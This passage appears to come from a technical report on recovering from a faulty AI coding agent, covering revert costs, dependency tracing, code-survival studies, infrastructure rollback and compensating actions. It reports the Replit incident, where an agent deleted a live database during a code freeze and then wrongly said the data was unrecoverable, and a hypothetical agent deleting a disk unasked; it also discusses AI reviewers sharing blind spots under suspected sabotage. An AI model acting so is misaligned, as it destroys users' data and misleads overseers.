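Meanwhile the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board made a better list of suspect commits by searching the kernel's history for ten email addresses (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021, *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*). These included private accounts, addresses at other universities where two of the researchers had worked, and addresses used under the false names. The search covered the whole commit message, so it also found commits that credited one of the researchers with reporting a bug. A separate search found later commits that repaired the suspect ones.

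The board listed 435 commits, compared with 258 in Kroah-Hartman's first search. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the university identified one address that the board had missed. The kernel's maintainers had accepted none of the four patches sent from it.

The reviewers finished in two weeks. One LWN reader counted 85 developers thanked in the report for their help, an average of about five commits each.

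| Result of the new review | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and still needing repair | 39 |
| Already repaired or reverted by others | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

A blanket revert would therefore have removed about nine correct commits for every one that still needed attention. None of the deliberately faulty patches had got into the kernel. One of the 39 was a patch from the experiment that turned out to be valid, and the maintainers removed it because its author had used a false name. The other 38 seem to have been honest mistakes.

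The final set in *"Revert and fix properly" patch series based on umn.edu re-review* (Kroah-Hartman, 2021) had 7 plain reverts and 31 reverts followed by a correct fix. Kroah-Hartman merged them in May, apart from a few that people had asked him to drop.

At the example firm's costs, reviewing and reverting would have been almost equally expensive in the kernel case. The 39 commits were 9% of the total, and at that rate reviewing a commit costs about $970 and reverting it costs $1,000. But most of the Minnesota commits were meant to fix bugs, and reverting a correct fix reopens the bug. If reopening a bug costs even $1,000 on average, and 80% of the commits were correct, the total cost of reverting a commit is about $1,800, so reviewing first was clearly the better policy.

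Reverting first would have made more sense if the deliberate patches had been getting through. One LWN reader argued that a project should immediately remove everything suspicious to protect its users, and restore it once someone has cleared it. That argument is strong when the suspected fault is malicious and could do damage within days. But after a single day's investigation, board member Kees Cook reported in the same thread on April 22 that most of the patches seemed to be in good faith (Cook, 2021), which greatly weakened the case for a mass revert.

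### Whether it matters who wrote the code

If a newer model can review the firm's whole codebase cheaply, the firm may not need to find out who wrote each commit. A bug in the checkout does the same damage whether a faulty agent, a sound agent or a person wrote it. At $20 per commit, an AI review of the 5,970 suspect commits costs about $119,000, and reviewing all 10,000 costs only $81,000 more. If the AI reviewer finds half of the serious faults, it is worth using on any commit with more than a 0.2% chance of one, which would include many commits written by people.

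AI companies already review their own code in much the same way. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from March 2026, describes a team of AI agents that reviews nearly every pull request at the company, regardless of who wrote it. Anthropic introduced the system because engineers were producing more code than their colleagues could read carefully. Anthropic reported that the share of pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, though a substantive comment need not identify a serious fault.

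The Minnesota case also offers some support for this view. Nobody reviewed 435 randomly chosen kernel commits from other contributors as closely, so there is no way to know whether a 9% share of mistakes was unusual.

The main weakness in the objection is that reviewers still miss many faults. After a review that finds nothing, the chance that a commit is faulty is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

If a reviewer finds 50% of serious faults, a clean review reduces a commit's chance of having one from 2% to 1%, or from 20% to 11%. In the example, keeping a commit costs more than reverting it once the chance of a serious fault is above 5%. The firm should therefore keep the 2% commit but not the 20% one, although both passed the same review. The firm had more reason to suspect the 20% commit before the review, largely because it knew that a faulty configuration wrote the payment code. A clean review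 would bring that commit below 5% only if the reviewer could find at least 79% of serious faults.

The other weakness is that a model can repeat its own errors. Suppose an agent has put the same faulty retry logic in 100 places. A reviewer with the same blind spot may approve all 100. If the reviewer instead had an independent 50% chance of spotting each one, it would almost certainly find some, and the engineers could then look for the rest.

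*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models in the same family are likely to have similar blind spots because they share much of their design and training. Without a separate statement of what the code should do, a reviewer from the agent's family can only compare the code with itself. The chance that both the agent and the reviewer miss a fault may then be close to the chance that either would miss it alone.

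There is some direct evidence that a model repeats its errors. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked the same model to turn a programming problem into a formal statement of what the program should do. When two of its attempts were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way about 25% of the time on one set of problems and 10% on another, so most pairs of errors differed. These were also mistakes in writing, and a model may sometimes recognize a mistake in review that it would make itself.

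A reviewer from another developer should help, but probably won't remove the problem. Kumar and colleagues tested five models from four developers, and all five found nothing in 19 of the 150 samples. Some of those bugs may be hard to see from the changed lines alone. After a rollback, the restored version is a particularly doubtful choice as the only reviewer, because it is closely related to the model that wrote the code.

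Repetition also makes the list of authors more useful. When a reviewer confirms one case of blind retrying, the same fault is more likely in that configuration's other commits, and the firm can move those commits from "review" to "revert" or give them to its best engineers. The confirmed case is much weaker evidence about code that other people wrote.

This inference is safer for a model than it was for the university. The Minnesota commits came from several people with different aims, and suspecting all of them did social harm. Roeck (2021), a maintainer replying in the same thread, wrote that he had become much less willing to accept small fixes from people he didn't know. One configuration's work all comes from the same weights and instructions, so a fault in one commit is better evidence about the others, and no innocent contributor loses standing when the firm checks them all.

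Whether the firm should search by author depends mostly on the kind of fault. If the fault is a recognizable error, the firm can search for the error directly. If the agent's work was only slightly worse than usual, as with Claude Code's length limit, its commits are only a little more likely to be faulty than anyone else's, and a general AI review is a sensible use of the money. Authorship matters most when the firm suspects sabotage. A clean review is then weak evidence that the code is safe, and the possible loss may be large enough to justify reverting work even if nobody has found a fault in it.

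## Reverting code that later code depends on

Git can usually revert a commit in seconds, but the program may break if people or agents have since written code that depends on that commit.

### What a revert does

A revert deletes the lines a commit added and restores the lines it deleted, but leaves the old commit in the history. Here are ten lines of code from the online shop. The faulty agent added a short version of its retry function to one file, and a week later an engineer used it in another:

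```python
# payments.py, from the agent's commit
def retry(call, attempts=5):
    for n in range(attempts):
        try:
            return call()
        except TimeoutError:
            pass
    raise TimeoutError("no reply")

# refunds.py, from the engineer's commit
from payments import retry
def refund(order, bank):
    return retry(lambda: bank.refund(order))
```

If someone reverts the agent's commit, Git deletes the seven lines of `retry` without reporting a conflict, because nobody has edited them. But `refunds.py` still imports `retry`, so Python stops with an error when it loads that file. In a compiled language such as Rust, the build would fail and the broken version would never reach a customer. If the engineer had put the import inside `refund`, the shop could run normally until somebody asked for a refund.

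Git reports a problem only when the text it has to revert has changed. If an engineer had lowered the number of attempts from five to three, Git would no longer find the line it was supposed to delete, so it would stop, mark the place and wait for someone to decide what the file should contain. Nobody can overlook a textual conflict like this, though it can take a while to resolve.

Some reverts change what the program does without causing any error. Suppose the agent changed a price function to return cents instead of dollars, and the engineer then wrote refund code that divides the result by 100. After a revert, the function returns dollars again but the refund code still divides by 100, so a customer owed $40 gets 40 cents. A test that checks the refund amount would catch the mistake, though tests are less reassuring if the suspect model wrote them.

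If both commits must be reverted, the engineer should revert the refund code first and then `retry`, so that the program works at every step. When a pull request came in through a merge commit, Git can revert the whole merge at once, but it still treats the original commits as merged. If the team later repairs the same branch and merges it again, the original changes will stay missing unless someone first reverts the revert commit.

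### Finding what depends on a commit

To find everything a revert could break, an engineer starts with the suspect commits and adds any commit that calls, imports or copies their code. The engineer then does the same for the commits just added, and continues until a search finds nothing new. Here is how this might go at the shop, starting from the retry function:

| Commit | What it adds | What it uses | When it joins the set |
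|---|---|---|---|
| A | Retry function | Nothing else here | Start |
| B | Refunds | A | Step 1 |
| C | Subscription renewals | A | Step 1 |
| D | Refund report | B | Step 2 |
| E | Pasted copy of the retry function in the warehouse's repository | A | Step 1 |
| F | Automatic stock orders | E | Step 2 |
| G | Sales tax | Nothing else here | Never |
| H | Monthly accounts | D and G | Step 3 |
| I | Login page | Nothing else here | Never |

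Three searches expand the set from one commit to four, then six, then seven, and a fourth adds none. The sales tax code isn't included, even though the monthly accounts use it, because it doesn't use anything the agent wrote.

From provenance records alone, the shop would have found only commit A. But the refund code and the stock system, which people wrote, depend on that commit, and because of it the refund code can now pay a customer twice and the stock system can order the same goods twice. Tracing the code that depends on a faulty commit therefore finds faults the commit has caused elsewhere, as well as code that a revert would break.

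Programming tools can list most calls and imports automatically. They are more likely to miss a call to a function whose name the program builds while running, or a request that one service sends to another over the network. Finding copies of the code requires a text search or the content hashes in a provenance record, and both may miss an edited copy. If the shop has published its code as a package, the shop may be unable to list the outside programs that use the package.

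Not everything in the set needs to change. The monthly accounts might use only the number of refunds, which could be the same with or without `retry`. Tracing functions instead of whole commits also helps, since a commit may contain ten functions when only one uses the suspect code.

### Re-running only what the fault affected

Recovering from a computer break-in poses a similar problem. An attacker changes some files and other people keep using the machine for weeks, so restoring an old backup would destroy their work along with the attacker's. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, a system for Linux computers that removes an attacker's changes and keeps everyone else's.

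During normal use, Retro takes regular snapshots of the files and logs what each program reads and writes. After a break-in, the administrator identifies the attacker's action. Retro restores the files that action changed, replaces the action with one that does nothing, and works forward through the log. For each later action that used an affected file, Retro keeps the original result if the input would be the same. Otherwise, it reruns the action with the corrected input and then checks whatever depended on the result.

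Suppose an attacker named Eve adds an account for herself to a computer's password file. The administrator later adds an account for Alice, and Alice logs in. Retro removes Eve's entry and adds Alice's again. Alice's login read the password file, but it used only her entry, which hasn't changed, so Retro doesn't repeat the login.

Checking inputs this way can save a lot of work. In one test, where an intruder had changed the administrator's password, Retro repaired one process (a running program) and four files. Without the check, it would have repaired 430 processes and 274 files.

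Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attacks, including two by real intruders on a machine set up to attract them, and it repaired the damage from all ten. Six repairs needed no help. In two, the administrator had to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and in the other two someone had to redo part of the work by hand. Logging slowed a conference's paper-submission website by 35% and used 4 gigabytes of storage a day, although a spare processor core removed nearly all the slowdown. Programs that make constant small requests to the operating system ran at about half speed and produced 100 to 150 gigabytes of logs a day.

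Retro did worst when the attacker had replaced the login program. Every later session depended on that program, so Retro had to repair 530 processes and 303 files whether or not it checked inputs. It also prompted the administrator to have every user's session redone by hand, which the researchers admitted would be impractical on a real system. A company would face much the same problem with a faulty function that all its programs use.

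A software company can use part of this method. Builds, tests and code generators normally give the same result from the same input, so engineers can repair a function, re-run whatever used it, and stop wherever the output matches the old one. Agent transcripts also record which files each session read, so after repairing `retry`, the shop could list the sessions that had read the faulty version.

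Re-running those sessions is harder. Retro had a small version of this problem with Alice's account. Linux gives each user a number, and with Eve's account gone, re-running the command that added Alice would have given her a different one. Retro would then have had to re-run everything Alice had done, so the researchers made the command try her old number first. An agent that repeats a coding task may make much bigger changes, such as choosing other function names, other files or another approach, and then every later commit that used its first version needs work too. An engineer's work is even harder to replay, because nobody logged what the engineer read or why it led to a particular design.

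Lecture notes from the University of Washington list both Retro and Git's rebase command as forms of "selective replay". A rebase can leave out a suspect commit when it reapplies the later ones, but it reapplies only their text changes. The refund code would still call `retry`, because its author wrote it when `retry` existed.

### How much agent code is still there months later

A revert gets harder as other people and agents edit the same lines. Three studies from 2026 measured how often this happens in public repositories, and their results at first appear to conflict.

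*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, January 2026) tracked 648,959 lines that agents and people had added to 215 repositories in 2,794 merged pull requests. By the end of 2025, at least five months after each merge, later commits had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human ones, with every pull request counting equally. The hazard ratio was 0.83, so at any given time an agent's line that was still intact was about 17% less likely to change than a human line of the same age in the same repository. The difference came mainly from GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex. Code from Devin, which works more independently, changed about as often as people's code.

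*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) studied 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026 and found no clear difference between how quickly agents' lines and human lines of the same age were lost within a repository. The estimated rate for agents' lines was 1.11 times the human rate (the hazard ratio), but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% below the human rate to 45% above it. Overall, 75.8% of agents' lines survived, compared with 65.6% of human lines, but these percentages pool lines of all ages and from all repositories, and the agents' lines were newer on average.

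Xia and Miller did find a difference in why code changed. At any given time, agents' lines were 49% more likely than human lines to change in a corrective commit, usually a bug fix. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines.

In November, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab reanalyzed their January data in 88 ways to see how much the choice of method affects the answer (*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, 2026).

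| Agents | Code lasted longer than people's | No clear difference | Code changed sooner than people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code | 24 analyses | 19 | 1 |
| Devin | 1 | 40 | 3 |

Devin's code looks more durable than human code if every line counts equally, because a single pull request held 42% of all Devin's lines and only 5% of those changed. It looks less durable if every pull request counts equally, although neither difference is clear. The results also depend on whether researchers treat lines from the same repository as independent evidence, even though one commit may change thousands of them together. If they do, 15 of the 22 comparisons across repositories show Devin's code changing sooner than people's, but only three show this if researchers account for lines changing together.

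The method also explains most of the disagreement between the January and July studies. The January result holds only when every pull request counts equally, whereas Xia and Miller counted every line. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, they got a ratio of 0.92, again with no clear difference. The finding about bug fixes is less secure. On the same data, the ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 when keyword rules sorted the commits and 1.37 when language models did, and neither was clearly different from 1. It seems safe to conclude that agents' code lasts about as long as people's, and possibly longer for some products, but whether it needs more bug fixes is still open.

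The studies also differ on who makes the changes. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that changed agents' code, while Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of the changes to agents' lines. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the first figure covers code merged by August 2025 and the second runs to May 2026, when agents were doing much more of the work. In the November analysis, when an agent changed agent-written code, it was nearly always the same product that had written the code. After a long exposure window, a faulty configuration will therefore have made some of the later edits to its own code, and the firm can revert those too.

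### How often a revert will apply cleanly

One edited line is enough to make a revert conflict, so whether a whole block of neighboring lines is intact matters more than how many single lines survive. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues found that later commits had changed 39.5% of the blocks that agents added and touched 84.2% of the files. These figures suggest that Git could remove about 60% of the blocks without a conflict. But many commits contain several blocks. If each of five blocks had an independent 60.5% chance of being intact, the whole commit would revert cleanly only 8% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because edits tend to cluster. Restoring an old copy of the whole file instead would erase later work in about five cases out of six.

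A firm could often revert an agent's code by reverting later commits first. But in Xia and Miller's data, about three-quarters of the commits that changed agents' lines also changed lines written by humans, so a firm that reverted them all would lose a good deal of its engineers' work.

Reverting the code is much easier if the firm finds the fault early. After 14 days, later commits had changed only 8.3% of lines written by Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, and 12.0% of those written by Devin.

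The three studies measured edits to the agents' lines, but none measured how much other code relied on those lines. By their measures, `retry` would count as untouched even with six commits depending on it, and the longer it stays untouched, the more dependants it is likely to gain. A company's private code may also change faster or slower than these public projects.

### Reverting or fixing forward

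Engineers can also fix forward, leaving the faulty commit in place and correcting it with new code. This is common in ordinary work. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found that 4.5% of 4,505 merged agent pull requests needed a later pull request to repair them within 30 days. In the same repositories, the odds of such a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's. When an agent's pull request was repaired, the same agent made the repair 69.6% of the time.

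That last figure matters to a firm with a faulty agent because the faulty configuration may have been repairing its own mistakes during the exposure window. A commit labeled as a fix therefore deserves no special trust.

Reverts don't seem to have become more common as agents write more code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. The share of pull requests labeled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%, while the revert rate stayed flat. The code may have been no worse than before. But the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so people may also have noticed fewer faults. Or they may have fixed faults with new changes instead of reverting. Xia and Miller estimated that agents' lines disappeared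 in reverts 42% more often than human lines, but the uncertainty ranged from 43% less often to three and a half times as often.

A flat revert rate is weak evidence of whether a company could undo months of one configuration's work. Everyday reverts usually undo one recent change that somebody has just noticed, whereas a bulk revert has to undo thousands of changes of different ages, many of which later code depends on.

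Reverting makes most sense when the code is recent and little else uses it. It is also the better choice when engineers suspect a fault but can't locate it, as with possible sabotage. Fixing forward suits a known fault in code that many programs call, but it works only if the engineers have understood the fault correctly, and the new code needs its own review.

Dependants also make a revert more expensive. In the earlier cost rule, a revert cost $1,000. If an engineer at $100 an hour needs an hour to check each of the retry function's six dependants, the total rises to $1,600. Reverting without a review would then be the cheapest option only if the chance of a serious fault were above 15%, up from 9.3%.

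As a first step, an engineer can edit one line of the retry function so that `retry` makes a single attempt, however many the caller asks for. The function keeps its name and inputs, so refunds and renewals still work, and it no longer repeats payments. The checkout will again fail when the card processor is slow, but the shop can tolerate that for a few days while engineers write a safe replacement and move the callers over one at a time. The warehouse's pasted copy needs the same edit, which is a good reason to trace copies before starting.

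Sometimes an agent has written so much of a program that there is no sensible version to revert to. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript outside a web browser, consisted of about 535,000 lines of code in the Zig programming language. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how Claude translated it into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. The example shows how large an agent's changes can be, and there is no suggestion that the rewrite was faulty.

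Soon after such a rewrite, a team could still return to the old version. Within a few months, it would have written new features and repairs in Rust, and none of that code would work in the Zig program. Reverting the agent's work would then mean abandoning the Rust program and rewriting all the later improvements in Zig. If a serious fault turned up at that point, the only realistic choice would be to fix the Rust program. The old version would still be useful, because engineers could run both programs on the same inputs and investigate every difference.

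## Undoing changes to live systems and data

Reverting or repairing the agent's code doesn't undo the changes the agent made directly to servers, databases and cloud accounts. Many of these systems keep no history, and they continue to change as people use them.

Restoring a configuration file may not restore the system it configures. Suppose the shop's agent had edited the deployment configuration to save storage, so that the servers kept their logs for 7 days instead of 90, and an engineer restored the old file three weeks later. The servers would keep using the 7-day setting until the next deployment, because most programs read their settings only when they start. Even then, they would have only 7 days of logs and would need another 83 days to build up the full 90. The deleted logs might be the ones the shop needed to trace the agent's other work.

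The file also has no effect on changes the agent made by another route, such as a command sent straight to the cloud provider.

### A port, a key and a disk

An engineer asks the agent to let a delivery company's software read the order database. The agent opens a network port so that computers outside the shop can connect. It creates an access key, a long secret that a program presents instead of a password. It also notices a disk that no server is using and deletes it to save money. Three weeks later, the shop learns that the agent's configuration was faulty.

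| Change | How to undo it | What the engineer needs | What may have happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a port | Delete the network rule | The cloud provider's audit log | Strangers may have connected and copied data |
| Created an access key | Disable the key, then delete it | The audit log | Someone may have copied the key, or used it to create other accounts |
| Deleted a disk | Create a new disk from a backup | A backup from before the deletion | The backup may have expired |

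*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring something exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever is undoing the change must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The port meets the first two conditions, since the engineer can close it in seconds. Whether it meets the third depends on who connected. The port was open to the whole internet for three weeks, so automated scanners almost certainly found it. The shop can see what they did only if it had already turned on logging of network traffic and database reads.

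The engineer should disable the key before deleting it, because a disabled key can be re-enabled if one of the shop's own programs turns out to need it. The engineer should then search the audit log for everything anyone did with the key, because an account that an intruder created with it will keep working after the key is deleted.

The disk meets the first condition only if there is a backup. The audit log records the disk's identifier and when it was deleted, but not its contents. "Unused" meant only that no server was connected to the disk, which may still have held last year's accounts. Even a perfect copy will have a new identifier, so any script that refers to the old identifier will fail.

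Provenance records would lead the engineer to all three changes, but they supply the earlier state for only two of them.

It can be hard to tell beforehand which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can call, 203 of which can change something. Their draft ratings put 115 of those 203 (57%) in the most severe of five classes, which includes anything that deliberately sends content to outsiders. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe. Sufi was the only reviewer and helped design the scale, so the review can't settle which ratings are right. But the disagreement is a reason not to let an agent act freely just because a list describes its tools as reversible.

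### Comparing declared infrastructure with what is running

Many companies use infrastructure as code, which means they describe their servers, databases and network rules in files, and a tool changes the cloud account to match. After someone restores an older version of the files, the tool compares them with what is running and lists the changes it would make. If the agent opened a network port by editing these files, restoring them will close it.

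The comparison normally covers only resources that the tool created or someone registered with it. If the agent created the order database with a direct command, the tool won't list it. The engineer has to get a full inventory from the cloud provider, subtract everything the files declare, and look up the rest in the audit log.

If the agent did declare the database in the files, restoring the older versions is worse. They don't mention the database, so the tool will plan to delete it and all the orders in it. Someone needs to read the plan before approving it.

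*Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) describes NSync, a system that finds undeclared changes from the record of requests to the cloud provider, which includes every change whether it was made through a file, a website or a typed command. NSync then updates the files to match what is running. That suits a company whose engineers made the changes on purpose, but after a faulty agent, it would add the open port to the files as an intended setting. The shop could use NSync's method to find the changes and leave out the step that updates the files.

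### Snapshots and the work they erase

A snapshot is a copy of a disk or database at one moment. Engineers can restore it without knowing what the agent did, but this also erases everyone else's work since the snapshot. If a shop takes 900 orders a day and restores a snapshot from three days ago, it loses the records of 2,700 orders that customers have already paid for.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an edit to small text files, in some cases after a second writer had changed the file. Restoring the whole file always erased the second writer's work. A more cautious rule restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the edit, so it couldn't undo the edit once somebody had. A three-way merge, which compares the original, edited and current versions, removed the first edit and kept the later work when the two were in separate paragraphs. When they overlapped, it left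 the decision to a person.

They found a similar problem in a database, where deleting a newly created table also deleted a row that another writer had since added. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that checked only for that match would have counted the undo as a success.

A safer method is to restore the snapshot to a separate machine and use it as a reference. The shop's engineers could compare Monday's copy of the order database with the live one and correct only the records that the nightly script damaged. They would need a way to identify those records, because the comparison will also list every order that a customer or support worker has changed since Monday. They could use data access logs to find the script's changes, if the shop has any.

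Some platforms also save checkpoints of an agent's progress through a task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that several studies from the same year show that restoring a checkpoint can make the agent repeat outside actions unless the platform has recorded which ones it has already taken. For example, an agent restored to a point before it paid a supplier may well pay the supplier again.

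### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. During a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that the data was gone for good. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that Replit had said its rollback did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version, but that this was wrong and "the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) reported that he had recovered the data manually. Vanlightly, who writes about data systems, also wrote that Lemkin got the data back, after ignoring the agent's advice and running the rollback.

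The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide had described the rollback feature all along. A rollback returned the app, including its database, to an earlier checkpoint and discarded everything after it. The agent may have made up its answer, or it may have lacked information about the feature. Either way, the guide was a better source than the agent on whether the damage could be undone.

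If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have spent a week rebuilding the records by hand. If he had then discovered the rollback, using it would have erased that work. He actually tried the rollback quickly and during a freeze, so there can't have been much later work to lose.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company had started to separate development databases from production ones automatically, had improved its rollback and was working on a mode that would let the agent plan without touching live code. If the separation works as he described, it is the most useful of these changes, because the agent would have no access to the production database and so couldn't delete it.

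### Compensating actions

No snapshot will return money to a customer whom the shop has charged twice. The shop needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets one it can't erase. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem built a method around this idea in 1987. They called a long job a saga and divided it into steps, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, each of which takes effect on its own and has a matching compensation, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ. If the job has to stop after step *j*, the compensations run backward from there:

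$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_2, C_1$$

Working backward makes sense because later steps often depend on earlier ones, but it isn't always the best order. When the agent's nightly script resubmits an order that had already gone through, it charges the card, tells the warehouse to send the goods and emails a receipt. Undoing these steps in strict reverse order would start with an email promising a refund that the shop hadn't yet made, and the warehouse might ship the goods in the meantime. The shop would do better to stop the shipment, then refund the card, and email the customer last. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for cloud developers, suggests starting with the changes where an inconsistency would do the most harm, and running some of the steps in parallel.

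Before any of this, the shop has to turn off the script, or it will create new duplicates every night. The shop also has to repair `retry`, which the refund code calls too.

The shop can find the duplicate charges without knowing which agent wrote what, because the card processor's records will contain two successful payments for one order number. The shop can use the provenance records to identify which weeks to search and which other programs contain copies of the fault.

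Compensations can fail too. The customer's card may have expired, or the payment processor may not respond. Microsoft advises recording progress, so that work can resume from the failed step, and designing every step so that repeating it does no further harm. If repeated attempts fail, the system should alert a person and give the reason. Even a successful compensation may not undo every effect. For example, refunding the second payment doesn't cover the overdraft fee that the customer's bank charged because of it.

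The hardest failure to handle is a missing reply, because the refund may or may not have gone through. The shop's agent originally went wrong in this situation. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how other agents handle it in 12 business tasks, such as renewing a subscription or sending a wire transfer. Each trial ran twice, once normally and once with the confirmation lost after the outside system had completed a request.

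The agents succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs. In the trials where they succeeded normally, they succeeded only 46.7% of the time without the confirmation. When the software simply tried again, it duplicated an outside effect in 53.3% of trials. On five tasks where nothing blocked a repeat, it duplicated the effect in all 400 trials.

An idempotency key is a unique label that lets the receiving system recognize a repeated request. Attaching one prevented every duplicate on the three tasks where that system checked for keys. It made no difference where the system ignored them, and the duplicate rate across all 12 tasks was still 45.4%. Keeping a log of the agent's own requests worked hardly better than blind retrying, because the log recorded what the agent had requested but not whether the outside system had done it. The main tests used two small open models that are far behind current ones,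 but two commercial models showed the same gap between normal tasks and recovery. A better model still can't see a confirmation that never arrived, though it can check what happened if the outside system provides a way to do so.

Several research systems automate compensation. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs an agent's actions and, when a task can't be completed, compensates for them, starting with the most recent. Planarian takes snapshots of local files and records a compensating action for each remote change. STRATUS has a separate undo agent with a list of everything the other agents have done, according to *POLAR* (2026). These systems deal with a task that has just gone wrong, but a company undoing a faulty model's work may start weeks later, after customers, employees and other agents have acted on the results. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance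 of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when several agents' actions are interleaved, undoing one agent's actions may require coordinating with the other agents.

Most agent software has no rollback mechanism yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found one in only 27 of the 435 works it covered. The survey recommends linking every outside action to the records that led to it. If a record later proved wrong, a company would have a list of the payments and messages to compensate for.

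### Debian's weak keys

Fixing a faulty program doesn't correct what it has already produced. If an agent had written a function that miscalculated sales tax, fixing the function would leave every wrong invoice unchanged. The best-documented case long predates coding agents and resulted from a human mistake in Debian, a widely used version of Linux.

Many programs rely on a library called OpenSSL to create secret keys. It needs random numbers that an attacker can't guess, and it gets them by mixing unpredictable bytes into a pool. In September 2006, Debian released a changed version that stopped a memory-checking tool from complaining. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009), in *When Private Keys are Public*, explain what went wrong. The altered function mixed in the length of each block of bytes but not the bytes themselves. Almost the only thing that still varied was the process ID, a number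 that Linux gives each running program, and there were just 32,768 of those. The result also depended on which of three types of processor the machine had and on three possible states of a settings file and the software that read it:

$$32{,}768 \times 3 \times 3 = 294{,}912 \text{ keys of each size}$$

The Debian Wiki gives 98,301 because it leaves out the last factor and one process ID. With either count, an attacker could generate the whole list within days, then look up a server's public key to find the matching private key.

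Debian published the corrected library on May 13, 2008, almost 20 months after the faulty one. Installing it did not strengthen the keys that the faulty version had already generated, so Debian told users to recreate them all in its advisory, Weimer's *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (2008). DSA keys, a type used for signatures, need a fresh random number for each signature, so users also had to replace any DSA key they had used on an affected machine, even if sound code had generated it. Passwords sent over a connection that relied on a weak key might also have leaked.

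The weak keys were fairly easy to recognize because there were so few possible ones that Debian could publish lists of them, along with tools that checked a key against the lists. Administrators didn't need to know who had made a key or on which machine. If the lists didn't cover a key, the file's date could help, since keys made before September 2006 were safe, but a backup or a wrong clock might have changed the date.

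Replacing the keys was slower. Weimer's *Debian alert DSA-1576-1 (openssh)* (2008) described an update to the software administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The update rejected listed keys where it could and offered to replace the server's own key. People had to replace their personal keys by hand, copy the new ones to every server they used and delete the old ones there. Websites needed new certificates from the authorities that vouch for their identity. Even then, an attacker with the old key and certificate could still impersonate the site to the many programs that never checked whether a certificate had been canceled.

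Yilek and colleagues checked more than 50,000 web servers almost daily, beginning four days after the announcement, and found weak keys on 751. About 30% of the servers that had a weak key at the start still had one almost six months later. In 16 cases, a certificate authority had renewed a certificate with the same weak key. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) reports that in 2013 researchers found such keys on 31,111 servers that accepted remote logins, or 0.34% of those they checked. *16 years of CVE-2008-0166* (Böck, 2024) reports them in 855 of 355,055 records that mail systems use to verify email signatures. Of those 855, 777 contained the same key, so one careless setup could account for most of the total. Even so, some weak keys were still in use 16 years after the fix, although the flaw was famous and there was a free test for it.

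### Effects outside the organization

Once an agent's action has affected another organization, undoing it usually requires that organization's help. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes building rollbacks, and a standard way to request them, into the systems that agents use to deal with others. Banks already cancel fraudulent payments, and social media companies take down posts. Similarly, a messaging service could withdraw a malicious message that was spreading from agent to agent. Two users could also agree that a sale between their agents is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other.

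Chan and colleagues expect resistance to rollbacks, because a merchant can't plan well if an unpredictable share of its sales may be undone. Governments might therefore have to require them, much as US law already gives cardholders the right to dispute fraudulent charges. Chan and colleagues also point to moral hazard. If undoing an agent's mistakes were easy, its developer and user would have less incentive to prevent them, and whoever ran the rollback service would bear the cost. Premiums or deductibles, as in insurance, might restore some of that incentive.

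This proposal has no test results, and it leaves open how to prevent abuse. A buyer who regretted a purchase could blame an agent for it. A provenance record from the harness would help a bank or merchant judge such a claim, if the buyer couldn't edit the record.

Some effects cannot be rolled back even if everyone cooperates. A company that has published a faulty software package can release a corrected version and withdraw the old one, but copies remain on the machines of everyone who installed it. For example, Python's main package registry lets a publisher mark a version as withdrawn so that new installations normally skip it, but anyone who requests that exact version can still get it. The publisher has to issue a warning and rely on users to read it.

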